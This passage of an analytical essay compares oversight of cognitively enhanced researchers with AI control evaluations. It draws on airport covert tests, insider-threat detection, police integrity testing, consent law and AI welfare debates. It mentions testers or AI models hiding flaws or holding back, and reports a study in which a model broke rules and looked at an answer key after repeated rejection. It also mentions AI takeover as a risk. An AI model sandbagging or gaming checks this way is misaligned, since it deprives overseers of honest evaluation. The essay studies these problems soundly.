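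The tester is also less able than the enhanced person he is playing. The organisation can try to compensate by giving its testers a full description of the safeguards, more time, and more people. These advantages help, but nobody knows how large they would have to be. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a close game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after a day of discussion.

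An enhanced tester would have the ability to find holes in the safeguards, but the organisation would have to trust her to use it. If she reports no holes, she may have found none, or she may be hiding one to use later. The organisation wanted safeguards because it did not know whether an enhanced person would deceive it like this.

It could check her effort by planting flaws. If it hides ten in a copy of the safeguards and she reports nine, she probably reports about 90 percent of flaws like those. But less able people designed the planted flaws, so she could report every one she recognises as planted and still keep quiet about a subtler flaw that nobody else knows about.

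Another check is to give two enhanced testers the same job separately. Suppose one reports 12 flaws, the other reports 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second tester found 8 of the first tester's 12, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the flaws, there are 10 ÷ ⅔ = 15 in total. The two lists cover 14 different flaws, so about one remains. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. But the method assumes that the testers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both testers keep quiet about the same serious flaw, the estimate stays at 15.

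Enhanced testers would still be useful, because the organisation can check and fix any flaw they report, whatever their motives. But if they report no flaws, it can't treat that as evidence of safety.

### AI models as stand-in testers

AI models might be able to stand in for the enhanced person. As of late 2026, they can solve some research problems that had defeated human specialists, and children enhanced as embryos would not start work for decades. By then, models might be better than any enhanced person at finding weaknesses in a safeguard. To satisfy the inequality, a model's best attempt only has to do at least as much damage as hers would, so the model doesn't have to resemble her.

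Any hole such a model found would be real. If it tried hard and found none, that would be good evidence that safeguards consisting mostly of software, such as rules about who can open which files, work. The model could make thousands of attempts in the time an ordinary tester made one.

A test in which a model plays the researcher would be much weaker evidence for safeguards that depend on people. A colleague who has known her for ten years may approve her request without reading it, and a model with no such friendship can't test whether he would. The model could play her in a simulated office, but other models or actors would have to play her colleagues, and the result would depend on how well they imitated people who trust her. The model also couldn't predict what she would want to do. It would have learned about people from text by and about ordinary people, since no adult with her abilities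 has ever written any.

The organisation would also need to know that the model was at least as good as she is at this task. It could compare their scores on puzzles, but she might be worse at puzzles and better at long-term planning. The model might also hold back, just as an enhanced tester might. Overseers can investigate this more easily with a model, because they can rerun it from a saved state, examine its activations, and train copies to try harder.

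Relying on this solution is somewhat odd, because much of the case for enhancing people is that nobody knows how to make very capable AI trustworthy. If an organisation had a model that was cleverer than its enhanced researchers and could be trusted to test them honestly, it would have much less need for the researchers.

### Covert tests of airport security

Governments already test safeguards against adversaries they can't control. At American airports, undercover testers try to carry guns and imitation bombs past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent who worked on cybercrime and national security, discussed such tests with Shlegeris in *Control & Computer Security*. Kelly (2025) thinks these tests are easy to run because the screeners look for something specific and finite.

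The official results are secret, but some have leaked. Screeners reportedly failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96 percent (The Washington Times, 2015). After another round in 2017, a source who knew the results told ABC News that a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark" (Security Sales & Integration, *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*).

Such figures mean different things depending on who the testers are. According to ABC News, John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, told Congress that testers knew the agency's procedures exactly and could hide items better than the best terrorists. If so, a high failure rate might exaggerate the danger from real terrorists. But John Roth, then inspector general of the department that includes the TSA, said that ordinary auditors with no special knowledge or training had carried out the 2015 tests. If untrained auditors can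 get through, many other people can too. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, his testimony to Congress, called the results from eight airports "disappointing and troubling".

An organisation with enhanced researchers could use the same reasoning. If ordinary employees can get past its safeguards, it knows it needs better ones, even without a tester as able as the researchers. If the employees fail, it has learned much less, because the researchers might still succeed.

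Who runs a test can also affect its result. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by Congress's auditors, compared tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by visiting teams from headquarters. It covered about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three six-month periods, screeners at passenger checkpoints caught fewer of the visitors' items than of the local testers', and the gap was larger than the TSA's quality standard allowed. Agency officials thought the visitors found it easier to keep their tests secret, and screeners who recognise a test will look better than they are.

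A separate TSA office, which tests the whole screening system, takes more care. Its testers have detailed stories about why they are traveling. They tell the head of airport security only just before a test begins, and they test several checkpoints at once. They leave after the first round because news of the test spreads quickly among screeners.

Even a well-hidden test covers only what its designers thought to include. The TSA's risk assessment for 2016 described 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for low-risk passengers. The following year, the office that tests screeners used 30 scenarios, and only one involved such a lane. Its officials had relied mainly on their professional judgement instead of the risk assessment. They could have consulted a list of known threats, but nobody has such a list for enhanced people.

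Testing also helps only if someone fixes the vulnerabilities it finds. GAO found that since 2015, TSA testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a process for dealing with them. By September 2018, the process had not formally resolved any.

### Staged crimes in real computer records

Testers can also add evidence of a fictional crime to an organisation's records, so nobody has to commit one. The TSA does this on a small scale. According to FEDweek, the agency projects fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice them.

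DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a much larger version in its Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) programme. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues reported its early results in 2013 in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. Monitoring software had recorded roughly 1,000 actions per person per day on the work computers of about 5,500 people in an unnamed organisation. A separate red team wrote stories about theft, sabotage and other misconduct, based on documented cases, and added the invented actions to the records of real employees whose normal work fitted the story.

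Each month the researchers searched the data without knowing whose records the red team had altered, and they received the answers only after producing their results. The staged misconduct affected about 0.2 percent of people and 0.08 percent of user-days (a user-day is everything one person did on one day).

The best detector scored 0.979 on the index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, so it ranked a staged user-day above an ordinary one 97.9 percent of the time. In a month with about 150,000 user-days, about 3,000 ordinary ones (2.1 percent) would still rank above the average staged one. But an investigator needs only one good lead. In October 2012 the red team staged two conspiracies of three people each. Someone working down the best detector's list would have reached one conspiracy at the 13th user-day and the other at the 17th, according to *Insider Threat Detection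 in PRODIGAL*, a 2017 report on the project by Goldberg, Young and colleagues.

Other detectors did badly, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with their quality. One that looked for unusual web browsing did poorly because the staged crimes hardly involved the web. Senator and colleagues concluded that their measurements were "only as perceptive as the ground truth they employ". A different set of invented crimes might have reversed the ranking.

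The later report covered 16 months and 54 staged cases based on 28 stories. The best detector changed from month to month, and the researchers could identify it only afterwards. On average, an automatic combination of many detectors scored within about five percent of the best one. It also usually beat detectors designed for the kind of crime the red team had staged. This is mildly encouraging for overseers of enhanced people, who would not know which crime to expect.

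They could add staged misconduct to an enhanced researcher's own records and see whether their analysts found it, without tempting or deceiving her. The analysts might have few people doing similar work to compare her with, but they could compare her activity with her own activity on other days, the approach that gave Senator and colleagues their best results.

ADAMS was designed to be realistic, whereas a control evaluation looks for the worst case. The red team worked independently of the people who built the detectors and didn't tailor its staged crimes to evade those detectors. It based its scenarios on cases involving ordinary employees, most of whom had been caught. Goldberg and colleagues say that neither they nor the red team considered the set of scenarios complete. Analysts who found every staged crime could still miss a crime by someone who had studied their methods and was much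 cleverer than the people who wrote the scenarios.

The researchers also couldn't measure the real rate of false alarms. They treated all the genuine activity as innocent, because malicious insiders are so rare. If a detector had found a real thief among the 5,500 people, they would have counted it as a false alarm.

### Testing a person instead of a safeguard

These tests measure how well screeners or detectors perform, and innocent people play the criminals. Screeners or detectors that do well give some protection against anyone who tries the same thing. An integrity test instead examines an employee's character, by staging an opportunity for misconduct without the employee's knowledge. Testers might hand a police officer a "lost" wallet full of cash and watch whether he reports all of it. If he does, they learn something about how that officer handles that temptation, but nothing about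 how well the police force would stop somebody else.

The New York police introduced such tests in the 1970s after a commission on corruption found that undercover operations revealed more than ordinary investigations did, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing*. Police forces now distinguish between random tests, which anybody can face and which are mainly meant to deter, and targeted tests, which are meant to catch or clear people already under suspicion.

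Resimić (2023), in *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, collected results from several countries.

| Programme | Kind of test | Number of tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1996 | Random | 355 | No criminal failures, 7 breaches of procedure |
| New York, 1996 | Targeted | 45 | 12 criminal failures, 1 breach of procedure |
| New South Wales, 1996–1999 | Targeted | 90 | 37% failed, 27% passed, the rest unresolved |
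| Romania, 2007–2010 | Both | 118 | 28% of 136 employees failed |
| Romania, 2011–2013 | Both | 206 | 16% of 239 employees failed |
| Hungary, about ten years | Suspicion or a high-risk job | 8,830 | 137 led to legal or disciplinary proceedings |

The New York figures are weaker evidence for targeted tests than they appear, because people already under suspicion are more likely to be corrupt and would fail more often even if both kinds of test were equally good. Most of the agencies that gave evidence to an Australian inquiry preferred targeted tests.

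The 355 random tests without a crime are also less reassuring than they seem. The usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.8 percent on the chance that an officer would commit a crime in such a test. But DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from a Geneva foundation that advises on police reform, reports that in 15 of 40 random tests reviewed that year the officers didn't seem to notice the bait. The officer was also alone in only 18 percent of random tests, compared with 67 percent of targeted ones, and officers may behave better in front of colleagues. If those shares applied to all 355 tests, and being alone was unrelated to noticing the bait, only about 40 tests involved an officer who was alone and noticed it. The upper bound for such officers is about 7 percent.

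Evidence that the tests deter people is weaker still, because none of these programmes had a comparison group. The failure rate in Romania fell, but that may be because officials got better at recognising tests or because the testers chose fewer people under suspicion. One account that Resimić cites reports that only a few New York officers a year failed random tests after a decade, while DCAF reports 54 failures in 486 tests in 2002. The two sources may have counted different things.

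In Moldova, officials reported 18 attempts to bribe or otherwise influence them in the seven and a half months before testing began in 2014, and 158 in the four and a half months afterwards. The tests may not explain the whole increase, because the government had also warned officials about them and held 472 training sessions on how to respond to bribes.

Almost all of these tests concern petty corruption. A researcher who cares nothing for money but wants to influence which AI systems people build would hand in every wallet. To test her, the testers would have to stage the opportunity she was waiting for, convincingly enough to fool someone cleverer than they are. Kelly and Shlegeris discussed a similar difficulty with spies. Insiders who sell secrets often go to great lengths to hide their identities and seldom accept a stranger's offer in a bar. Recruiting a source takes a lot of skill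 and time, so a realistic sting would too.

### Entrapment and the limits of a fair test

Legal limits make it harder still to test someone's character thoroughly. In American law, a defendant can plead entrapment if the authorities induced him to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed. Australia has no such defence, but witnesses told a committee of the Parliament of Australia that courts there can refuse to hear evidence obtained this way. They also explained that a proper integrity test gives the person an equal opportunity to pass or fail, so testers may leave a wallet on a table but may not press someone to take the money.

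In a control evaluation, the red team looks for the policy that does the most damage, even if the model would never have adopted it without being told to. If testers treated an employee this way, they would keep raising the offer or the pressure until she gave in. They would learn that she had a breaking point, as most people presumably do, but not whether she would ever have reached it without them. Fairness to the person therefore rules out the extreme cases that a control evaluation is designed to explore.

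Kelly adds that American investigators need enough grounds for suspicion before they run a sting. He thought it would be highly unusual to pick an employee at random and test whether that person would give away secrets. Being untrusted is not grounds for suspicion, so an organisation following Kelly's rule could not run a sting on an enhanced researcher until she had done something suspicious, even though safeguards are supposed to work before then.

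Milder tests are common. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks the link. Kelly once fell for one himself, and has never heard of anyone losing a job over it. Employers use the results mainly to decide who needs training, so these tests measure carelessness more than dishonesty.

People can also misuse integrity tests. The association representing Australia's federal police warned the parliamentary committee that a corrupt senior officer could use one to get rid of a junior colleague who had begun to raise concerns. It therefore wanted outside oversight of any testing programme. A manager could misuse a test in the same way against an enhanced researcher who had reported a safety problem.

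The other difficulty is cost. The Australian Federal Police estimated that a dedicated testing unit would cost 8 million Australian dollars. Shlegeris pointed out to Kelly that developers can spread such costs over all the work they get from a model, which he compared to an employee who lives for a million years. A thousand person-years of stings might be worth the expense for such an employee. But an enhanced researcher might work for only forty years, and an organisation with twenty of them would need to design a separate test for each.

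## Rights, consent and the freedom to refuse

Even with unlimited money and time, an organisation could not test its researchers as thoroughly as developers test a model. Some obstacles are technical, since nobody knows how to copy a person or read her plans from her brain. Others are legal or moral, and they restrict things overseers could easily do, such as reading a researcher's private messages. Better technology would remove only the technical obstacles. If brain scanners could reveal more, enhanced people would depend more on rules about who may use the scanners.

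Only law and morality would protect an emulated person, a human mind run as software, from unwanted testing. Operators could put her through a thousand staged temptations and erase her memory of each one afterwards, as they do with a model. Many people would still think she had a right to refuse the tests.

### Consent in research

Modern rules on human experiments go back to 1947, when an American military tribunal in Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The judges set out ten principles, now known as the Nuremberg Code. They called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and said that a subject who feels unable to continue must be free to end the experiment.

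The Common Rule, which governs most research that US federal agencies fund or conduct, requires researchers to explain the purpose and risks of a study and lets participants refuse or withdraw at any time without penalty. The right to withdraw would cause overseers particular trouble. An enhanced researcher could leave a control evaluation as soon as she disliked the direction of the questions, while a model can't do this. Those with something to hide might be the most likely to leave.

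The rule leaves some room for deception. An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the waiver won't harm the participants' rights or welfare. Psychologists use these waivers to hide the purpose of an experiment until it is over. But a staged temptation that could end somebody's career would hardly count as minimal risk.

But the Common Rule covers only research, which it defines as systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. An employer that scans its staff to decide whom to trust isn't doing research. The rule also excludes intelligence and national security operations that an agency has authorised. So a researcher could refuse a brain scan for a scientific study without penalty, but if the same scan were for security purposes, she would have to rely on employment and privacy law for protection.

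### What employers may do

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses one. Its definition of a lie detector includes devices similar to a polygraph that are used to judge a person's honesty, so a brain scanner used that way would probably count. A company investigating a particular theft or act of sabotage may ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take a polygraph test, but can't fire her merely for refusing. This exception covers only polygraphs, so the company still couldn't ask her to take the brain scan.

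Government employers are exempt from the Act. The federal government may also test people who work for certain defence and intelligence contractors. An enhanced researcher could therefore refuse a test at a private AI company and keep her job, but might have to take the same test to work at a government laboratory.

European law is stricter about everyday monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had fired him for sending personal messages from a work account. The company had read and transcribed messages to his brother and fiancée. The judges said the Romanian courts should have checked whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages, whether it had a good reason to, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

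Two years later, in *López Ribalda v. Spain*, the same court accepted hidden cameras above a supermarket's tills. The managers had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft, and they filmed for only ten days. An employer that secretly watched a researcher merely because she was enhanced could not rely on that ruling.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned the use of AI at work to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "safety" as the protection of life and health, not property. An organisation guarding dangerous systems might try to use the safety exception. It might also argue that the ban doesn't cover detecting a plan to betray an employer, because the ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also mentions intentions. The Act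 doesn't apply to systems used only for defence or national security.

For people enhanced as embryos, the most important American law may be the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. It bars employers with at least 15 employees from using genetic information in hiring, firing or assigning work and, with narrow exceptions, from asking for it. A company that singled out some researchers for extra monitoring because a clinic had selected or edited their genomes would probably break the law, but it could still monitor everyone who did the same job.

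### Rules about brain data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then used a headset made by the American company Emotiv. In 2023 Chile's supreme court ordered the company to delete his brain data.

Pluribus News counted five US state laws on neural data by mid-2026, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Delaware's legislature had passed a sixth, which was awaiting the governor's signature. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* reports that, as of 2026, Congress had passed none of the neural data bills its members had introduced.

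These laws do little for employees. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), a briefing for Vermont's legislature, explains that states have mainly added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their consumer privacy laws. Montana instead extended its genetic privacy act, according to LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam*. A consumer law that protects someone who buys a headset to play games may not protect her when her employer provides the headset. Colorado's privacy act excludes people acting as employees, although California's covers workers.

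UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025, says employers should consult workers before introducing brain-reading devices and decide on their use jointly with them. Each worker should have to opt in actively and be able to opt out at any time. Employers should not use the data for purposes the workers haven't agreed to, or collect it outside working hours. The recommendation also rules out using neurotechnology for social control. However, Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* points out that it isn't legally binding.

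Consent to a brain recording is also difficult because people can't easily choose which thoughts they share. The implants in the inner-speech study picked up silent counting that participants hadn't meant to reveal. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, said in Michigan Public's *These brain implants speak your mind* that privacy safeguards may depend on our having more control over our thinking than we do. A researcher who agreed to a scan about her work might also reveal that she was thinking about her divorce. Since she couldn't control what the recording contained, the agreement would have to restrict how overseers used it.

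### Access in exchange for scrutiny

Some people already agree to unusual government scrutiny because they want something in return. To get an American security clearance, an applicant lists past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and authorises investigators to check the answers. She accepts further checks for as long as she has access to secrets. If she finds this intolerable, she can decline and look for other work.

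Officials can deny a security clearance without proving that the applicant is dangerous. Under US guidelines, they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance. This standard fits people who are untrusted in the sense used here, because an official can refuse them access for lack of evidence without accusing them of anything.

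America's nuclear weapons laboratories are perhaps the closest precedent for a group of enhanced researchers, because they give very able scientists access to very dangerous knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) reports that the department began screening about 800 people with polygraphs in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. Later that year Congress ordered it to expand the programme to 13,000 people, and at one point the department expected to cover more than 20,000.

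Scientists at the laboratories criticised the test's validity, and in 2003 the National Research Council's review supported their criticism. Congress had already told the department to take the review into account. In 2006 the department began requiring a specific cause to screen anyone, which reduced the number of people covered to between 2,000 and 2,500. The causes included signs of secret dealings with foreigners, an assignment that required a test, and random selection. The department also decided that it would not deny anyone access to information or programmes solely because of a polygraph result.

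Scrutiny in this case increased as political alarm grew, and it took seven years to ease. The scientists could at least object publicly at the time. An organisation with twenty irreplaceable researchers would have to take their objections even more seriously. That would protect the researchers from pointless checks, but it could also weaken useful ones, as happened with the nurses in Udaipur.

### Whether the agreement would be free

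Philosophers of coercion often distinguish offers from threats by comparing what is proposed with what the person is already entitled to. A mugger's demand is a threat because you are already entitled to keep your wallet. An organisation that says "let us monitor you and you can work on our most dangerous system" is making an offer, provided nobody is entitled to work on that system. By this standard, a clearance is voluntary even if the applicant badly wants the job.

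The answer changes if every laboratory in a field adopts the same condition. Suppose an enhanced biologist has spent fifteen years learning her field. If all its laboratories require brain scans of anyone who studies cells, she can refuse only by giving up a profession she could reasonably expect to keep. If they require the scans only for work with dangerous viruses, refusing means losing one speciality.

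European data protection law requires consent to monitoring to be freely given, and regulators consider that employees can rarely give it freely because they depend on their employers. An employer therefore usually needs another legal basis and has to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. This requirement is useful for overseers because it makes them justify a check by what it achieves, not by the employee's signed consent.

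Enhanced people might face more pressure to consent than other specialists, because under plans for them to solve AI alignment, their parents, teachers and governments would have expected this work of them since childhood. UNESCO warns that workplace brain monitoring can put implicit pressure on workers and lead to discrimination against those who refuse. An organisation could reduce the pressure by offering people who refuse other worthwhile work with similar pay and no access to dangerous systems.

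A researcher who resigns can end the monitoring, but she can't return what she has learned, and nobody can restore her to the state she was in when she was hired. Intelligence agencies deal with this by imposing duties that continue after employment. Former CIA officers, for example, have to submit their writing for review before they publish it. An enhanced researcher would need to know about any such duties before she started, because they would leave her less free to withdraw than she might assume.

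### What a refusal reveals

If nineteen of twenty researchers accept a scan and one refuses, the others will probably wonder whether she is dangerous. As with a failed polygraph, how strongly they should suspect her depends on how common dangerous people are and how much more likely dangerous people are than honest people to refuse.

Suppose that one person in 100 is dangerous. The invented figures below show how much depends on who refuses.

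| Dangerous people who refuse | Honest people who refuse | Chance that someone who refuses is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 11% |
| 30% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.25% |

In the bottom row, a refusal is evidence of honesty. This could happen if dangerous people took the test because they thought they could pass and didn't want to draw attention by refusing. Honest people may refuse because they have an illness or an affair to keep private, belong to a group that governments have persecuted, or object on principle. They may also have read about the test and fear failing it, since about one honest person in six would fail at the sensitive polygraph setting described earlier.

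The shares of honest and dishonest people who refuse can also change as testing becomes more common. If a test were accurate and harmless, honest people would volunteer to show that they had nothing to hide. Each volunteer would make the remaining refusals look worse, so more people would volunteer, until hardly anyone could refuse without arousing suspicion. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen even if nobody orders anyone to take the test, so a law that only forbids compulsion can't prevent it. This is why the American polygraph law also stops most employers from asking workers to take a test.

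Under US guidelines, officials will normally deny a security clearance to anyone who refuses without good reason to cooperate with required checks. That is defensible as a rule about access, because the officials still lack the information they need. But the refusal gives them no grounds for treating the person as a suspect anywhere else.

### People enhanced as embryos

An adult who chooses an implant can first consider the scrutiny it is likely to bring, but someone whose parents selected her from among many embryos had no say. If overseers monitored her because of how she was conceived, she would be burdened by a decision that other people made before she was born.

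The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls. He planned to follow their health until they were 18 and then ask for their own consent to continue. In 2022 the Chinese bioethicists Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng proposed a special centre to look after the girls and a third edited child. Other scientists welcomed the discussion, but many feared that the centre would lead to unnecessary surveillance of the children, even though it was meant to care for them and nobody suspected them of anything.

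Parents can consent to medical research for a child, usually with the child's own agreement if she is old enough, but they can't sign away her freedom as an adult. UNESCO's recommendation advises against using neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children, but it doesn't cover embryo selection.

The fairest rule would probably base scrutiny on a person's access. Everyone who could release a dangerous AI system would undergo the same checks, whether or not a clinic had selected their genome. This would comply with the genetic discrimination law. It also makes sense for security, because an ordinary colleague with the same access could do serious damage.

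A rule against judging people by their genes would be harder to defend if a particular enhancement turned out to be harmful. Suppose doctors discovered that one set of edits, used in a single year, left many people with little concern for others. Having those edits would be evidence of a risk, and ignoring it would mean either missing something important or subjecting everyone to checks that only a few needed. Under present American law, an employer could not use this evidence. A legislature could make an exception, but it would be allowing employers to treat people as dangerous because of their genes, even though most of those people might have done nothing wrong.

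### Equal status and greater power

All this assumes that enhanced people would have the same basic rights as anyone else. The philosopher Allen Buchanan defended that assumption in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He argued that anyone who can understand reasons and act on them passes the threshold for being a person, and that being better at it doesn't make someone more of a person. We already think this way about ordinary differences in ability; a brilliant mathematician has no greater right to life than her neighbour. On his view, enhanced people would have the same right to refuse as anyone else.

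Nicholas Agar is less sure that personhood is the highest threshold of moral status. Most people think that a stone has no moral status, a mouse has some and a person has more. Agar argues that a being with much greater abilities than ours might have a higher status still, even if we can't describe why, just as a mouse can't understand why a person has a higher status than it does. In an emergency, the interests of such beings might justify sacrificing ours, as many people now think it right to sacrifice animals in medical research. He concludes that creating them would be wrong.

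One reply to the comparison with mice is that an enhanced person could explain herself to us and listen to our objections, even if we followed her reasoning slowly, whereas we can't explain to a mouse why we are experimenting on it. That seems a good reason to think of enhanced and unenhanced people as equals. Overseers would be in a worse position if Agar were right and enhanced people had a stronger claim than others to be left alone, or if enhanced people merely came to believe they had one.

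People with unusual power can have extra duties and still have equal status. Judges disclose their finances, and airline pilots have regular medical examinations. In 1989 the US Supreme Court allowed the customs service to drug-test employees who wanted jobs intercepting drugs or carrying guns, even though it didn't suspect any of them individually. Each of these duties comes with a job that people can decline.

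Nobody could resign from a duty to accept monitoring if it came with intelligence itself. Overseers would monitor an enhanced child for what she might do one day, and to be consistent, they would have to monitor an ordinary child prodigy too. Duties that come with access are much easier to defend, but they would miss a sufficiently able person who might do great harm without any special post, using equipment that anybody can buy. Governments could respond by restricting the equipment, which would affect everyone equally.

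### What may follow suspicion

When overseers suspect a model, they can stop it within seconds, then retrain or delete it, without telling it why or being certain they are right. A person is owed due process, meaning a fair procedure before an authority takes away something important. American courts decide how much procedure is enough by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how far extra steps would prevent one, and how much those steps would burden the government.

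Taking away access is the mildest response, and an organisation can do it before investigating. Someone who loses an American security clearance should normally get a written explanation, the chance to see the records and reply, and an appeal, and she can hire a lawyer. But the explanation only has to be as detailed as national security permits. Overseers of enhanced people would face the same dilemma in every case. Explaining what aroused their suspicion would teach the person and her colleagues what the monitoring can detect, but without an explanation she couldn't show that the overseers had made a mistake.

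Officials can also abuse the procedure. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the first atomic bomb, after he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, and the lawyers never saw some of the evidence. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US Department of Energy cancelled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

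In a footnote to his essay on enhancement, Beren Millidge raises a harder case, in which 10 percent of a generation of enhanced people turn out to be highly capable sociopaths plotting to take over. He asks whether we would execute them, imprison them for life or try to brainwash them, and thinks every answer leads quickly towards dystopia.

The first difficulty is identifying the plotters. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 would be plotting. A test as accurate as the polygraph on its sensitive setting would catch 80 of them but also fail 144 innocent people. On the strict setting, it would fail only about four innocent people, but it would catch 20 plotters and miss the other 80. Locking up the whole group would mean imprisoning 900 innocent people along with the 100 plotters.

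The law also limits what can be done with those who are correctly identified. People who agree to commit a crime can be guilty of conspiracy before they carry it out, so evidence of a plot could support a prosecution, but having a dangerous character isn't a crime. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the state wanted to keep a man in a psychiatric hospital after his psychosis had ended, because doctors thought his antisocial personality might make him dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the state couldn't hold him for that reason alone.

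Retraining enhanced humans would be even harder to justify. International human rights law allows governments to restrict privacy for good reasons, but it treats freedom of thought as absolute. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested in 2021 that this freedom protects people from being forced to reveal their thoughts, being punished for them, or having them altered by illegitimate means.

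Millidge's list leaves out the approach of a clearance system, which keeps dangerous things away from people nobody has good reason to trust. Such a system doesn't need to identify which tenth of the group is plotting. For a few hundred researchers, this might be unfair to many but tolerable. At the scale Millidge considers, with ten million enhanced children a year, it would exclude millions of innocent people from important work, and society might already depend on those people. The rules would have to be in place before the first enhanced people took powerful positions.

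### Whether control could wrong a model

Nobody needs a model's consent at present, because the law treats it as property. Some American states have legislated to keep it that way. Idaho's 2022 statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI personhood or consciousness or contain related provisions, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A Kentucky legislator announced another in September, which would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, according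 to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

Laws that deny AI legal personhood may make the question harder to reopen. The Regulatory Review objects that they close it permanently, but a legislature can repeal them. These laws also don't rule out other protections for AI, since animals aren't legal persons and the law still protects them from cruelty. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the states that have enacted these laws have also declared embryos to be people. In those states, an enhanced human could therefore have legal protection before birth, while no AI could become a legal person, however capable it was.

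Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that safety measures might wrong AI systems if those systems have interests. Developers confine models, deceive them in tests, monitor them, alter their values and shut them down. Doing any of this to a human without consent would raise serious moral objections. Long and colleagues concluded that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong and that researchers should look for ways to promote both.

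In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, states flatly that AIs are not conscious and don't suffer. He also warns that a model trained to think it may have rights could be impossible to control. That warning deserves attention, but it is about the consequences of granting rights and can't show that models have no interests. His claim that AIs are not conscious is more confident than the evidence allows, because experts still disagree about whether an AI could be conscious.

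In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that present AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one might lack what personhood requires, a single subject whose experiences continue over time. Frontier systems increasingly run as swarms of copies. This matters for judging measures such as resets, which apply to models but not to people. If a thousand copies run for a minute each and nothing connects their experiences, it isn't clear whom a reset would wrong. But a creature can suffer without a long life or a unified life story, so the argument is stronger against rights such as owning property than against protection from suffering.

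Others accept that models might have interests but doubt that control harms them overall. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?* reports the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. *Understand, align, cooperate* acknowledges real conflicts between safety and welfare but calls the choice between them a false one, because many of the best ways to protect AI systems also protect humans. For example, a model whose goals matched its developers' would need less confinement. This helps control research little, because that research has to assume that the goals may not match.

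Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, give developers a reason to care about welfare even if models feel nothing. They study "functional welfare", meaning behaviour that resembles doing well or badly and that varies with how well the model represents itself as doing at its goals. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, it expressed more frustration and broke rules more often. The share of runs in which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Training the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking.

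The results come from one model, and Jhaveri and colleagues call them preliminary. But they suggest that testing a fresh copy could miss how the model behaves after a long series of failures, and the researchers recommend including such a history in evaluations. Their remedy of training the frustration away is ordinary maintenance if the frustration matters only for safety. It is harder to justify if the model has interests, because the training might relieve the model's distress or only remove the signs of it, and either way would alter the model without its consent.

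Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude calls questions about the model's moral status and welfare "deeply uncertain", and the company already takes some precautions. It has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as it exists. Since 12 November 2026, its usage policy has also prohibited sustained and needless cruelty to its models, a ban reported in *Is AI conscious?* (Elgan, 2026), a column that mocks the idea. The ban doesn't apply to model testing, so it doesn't restrict control evaluations.

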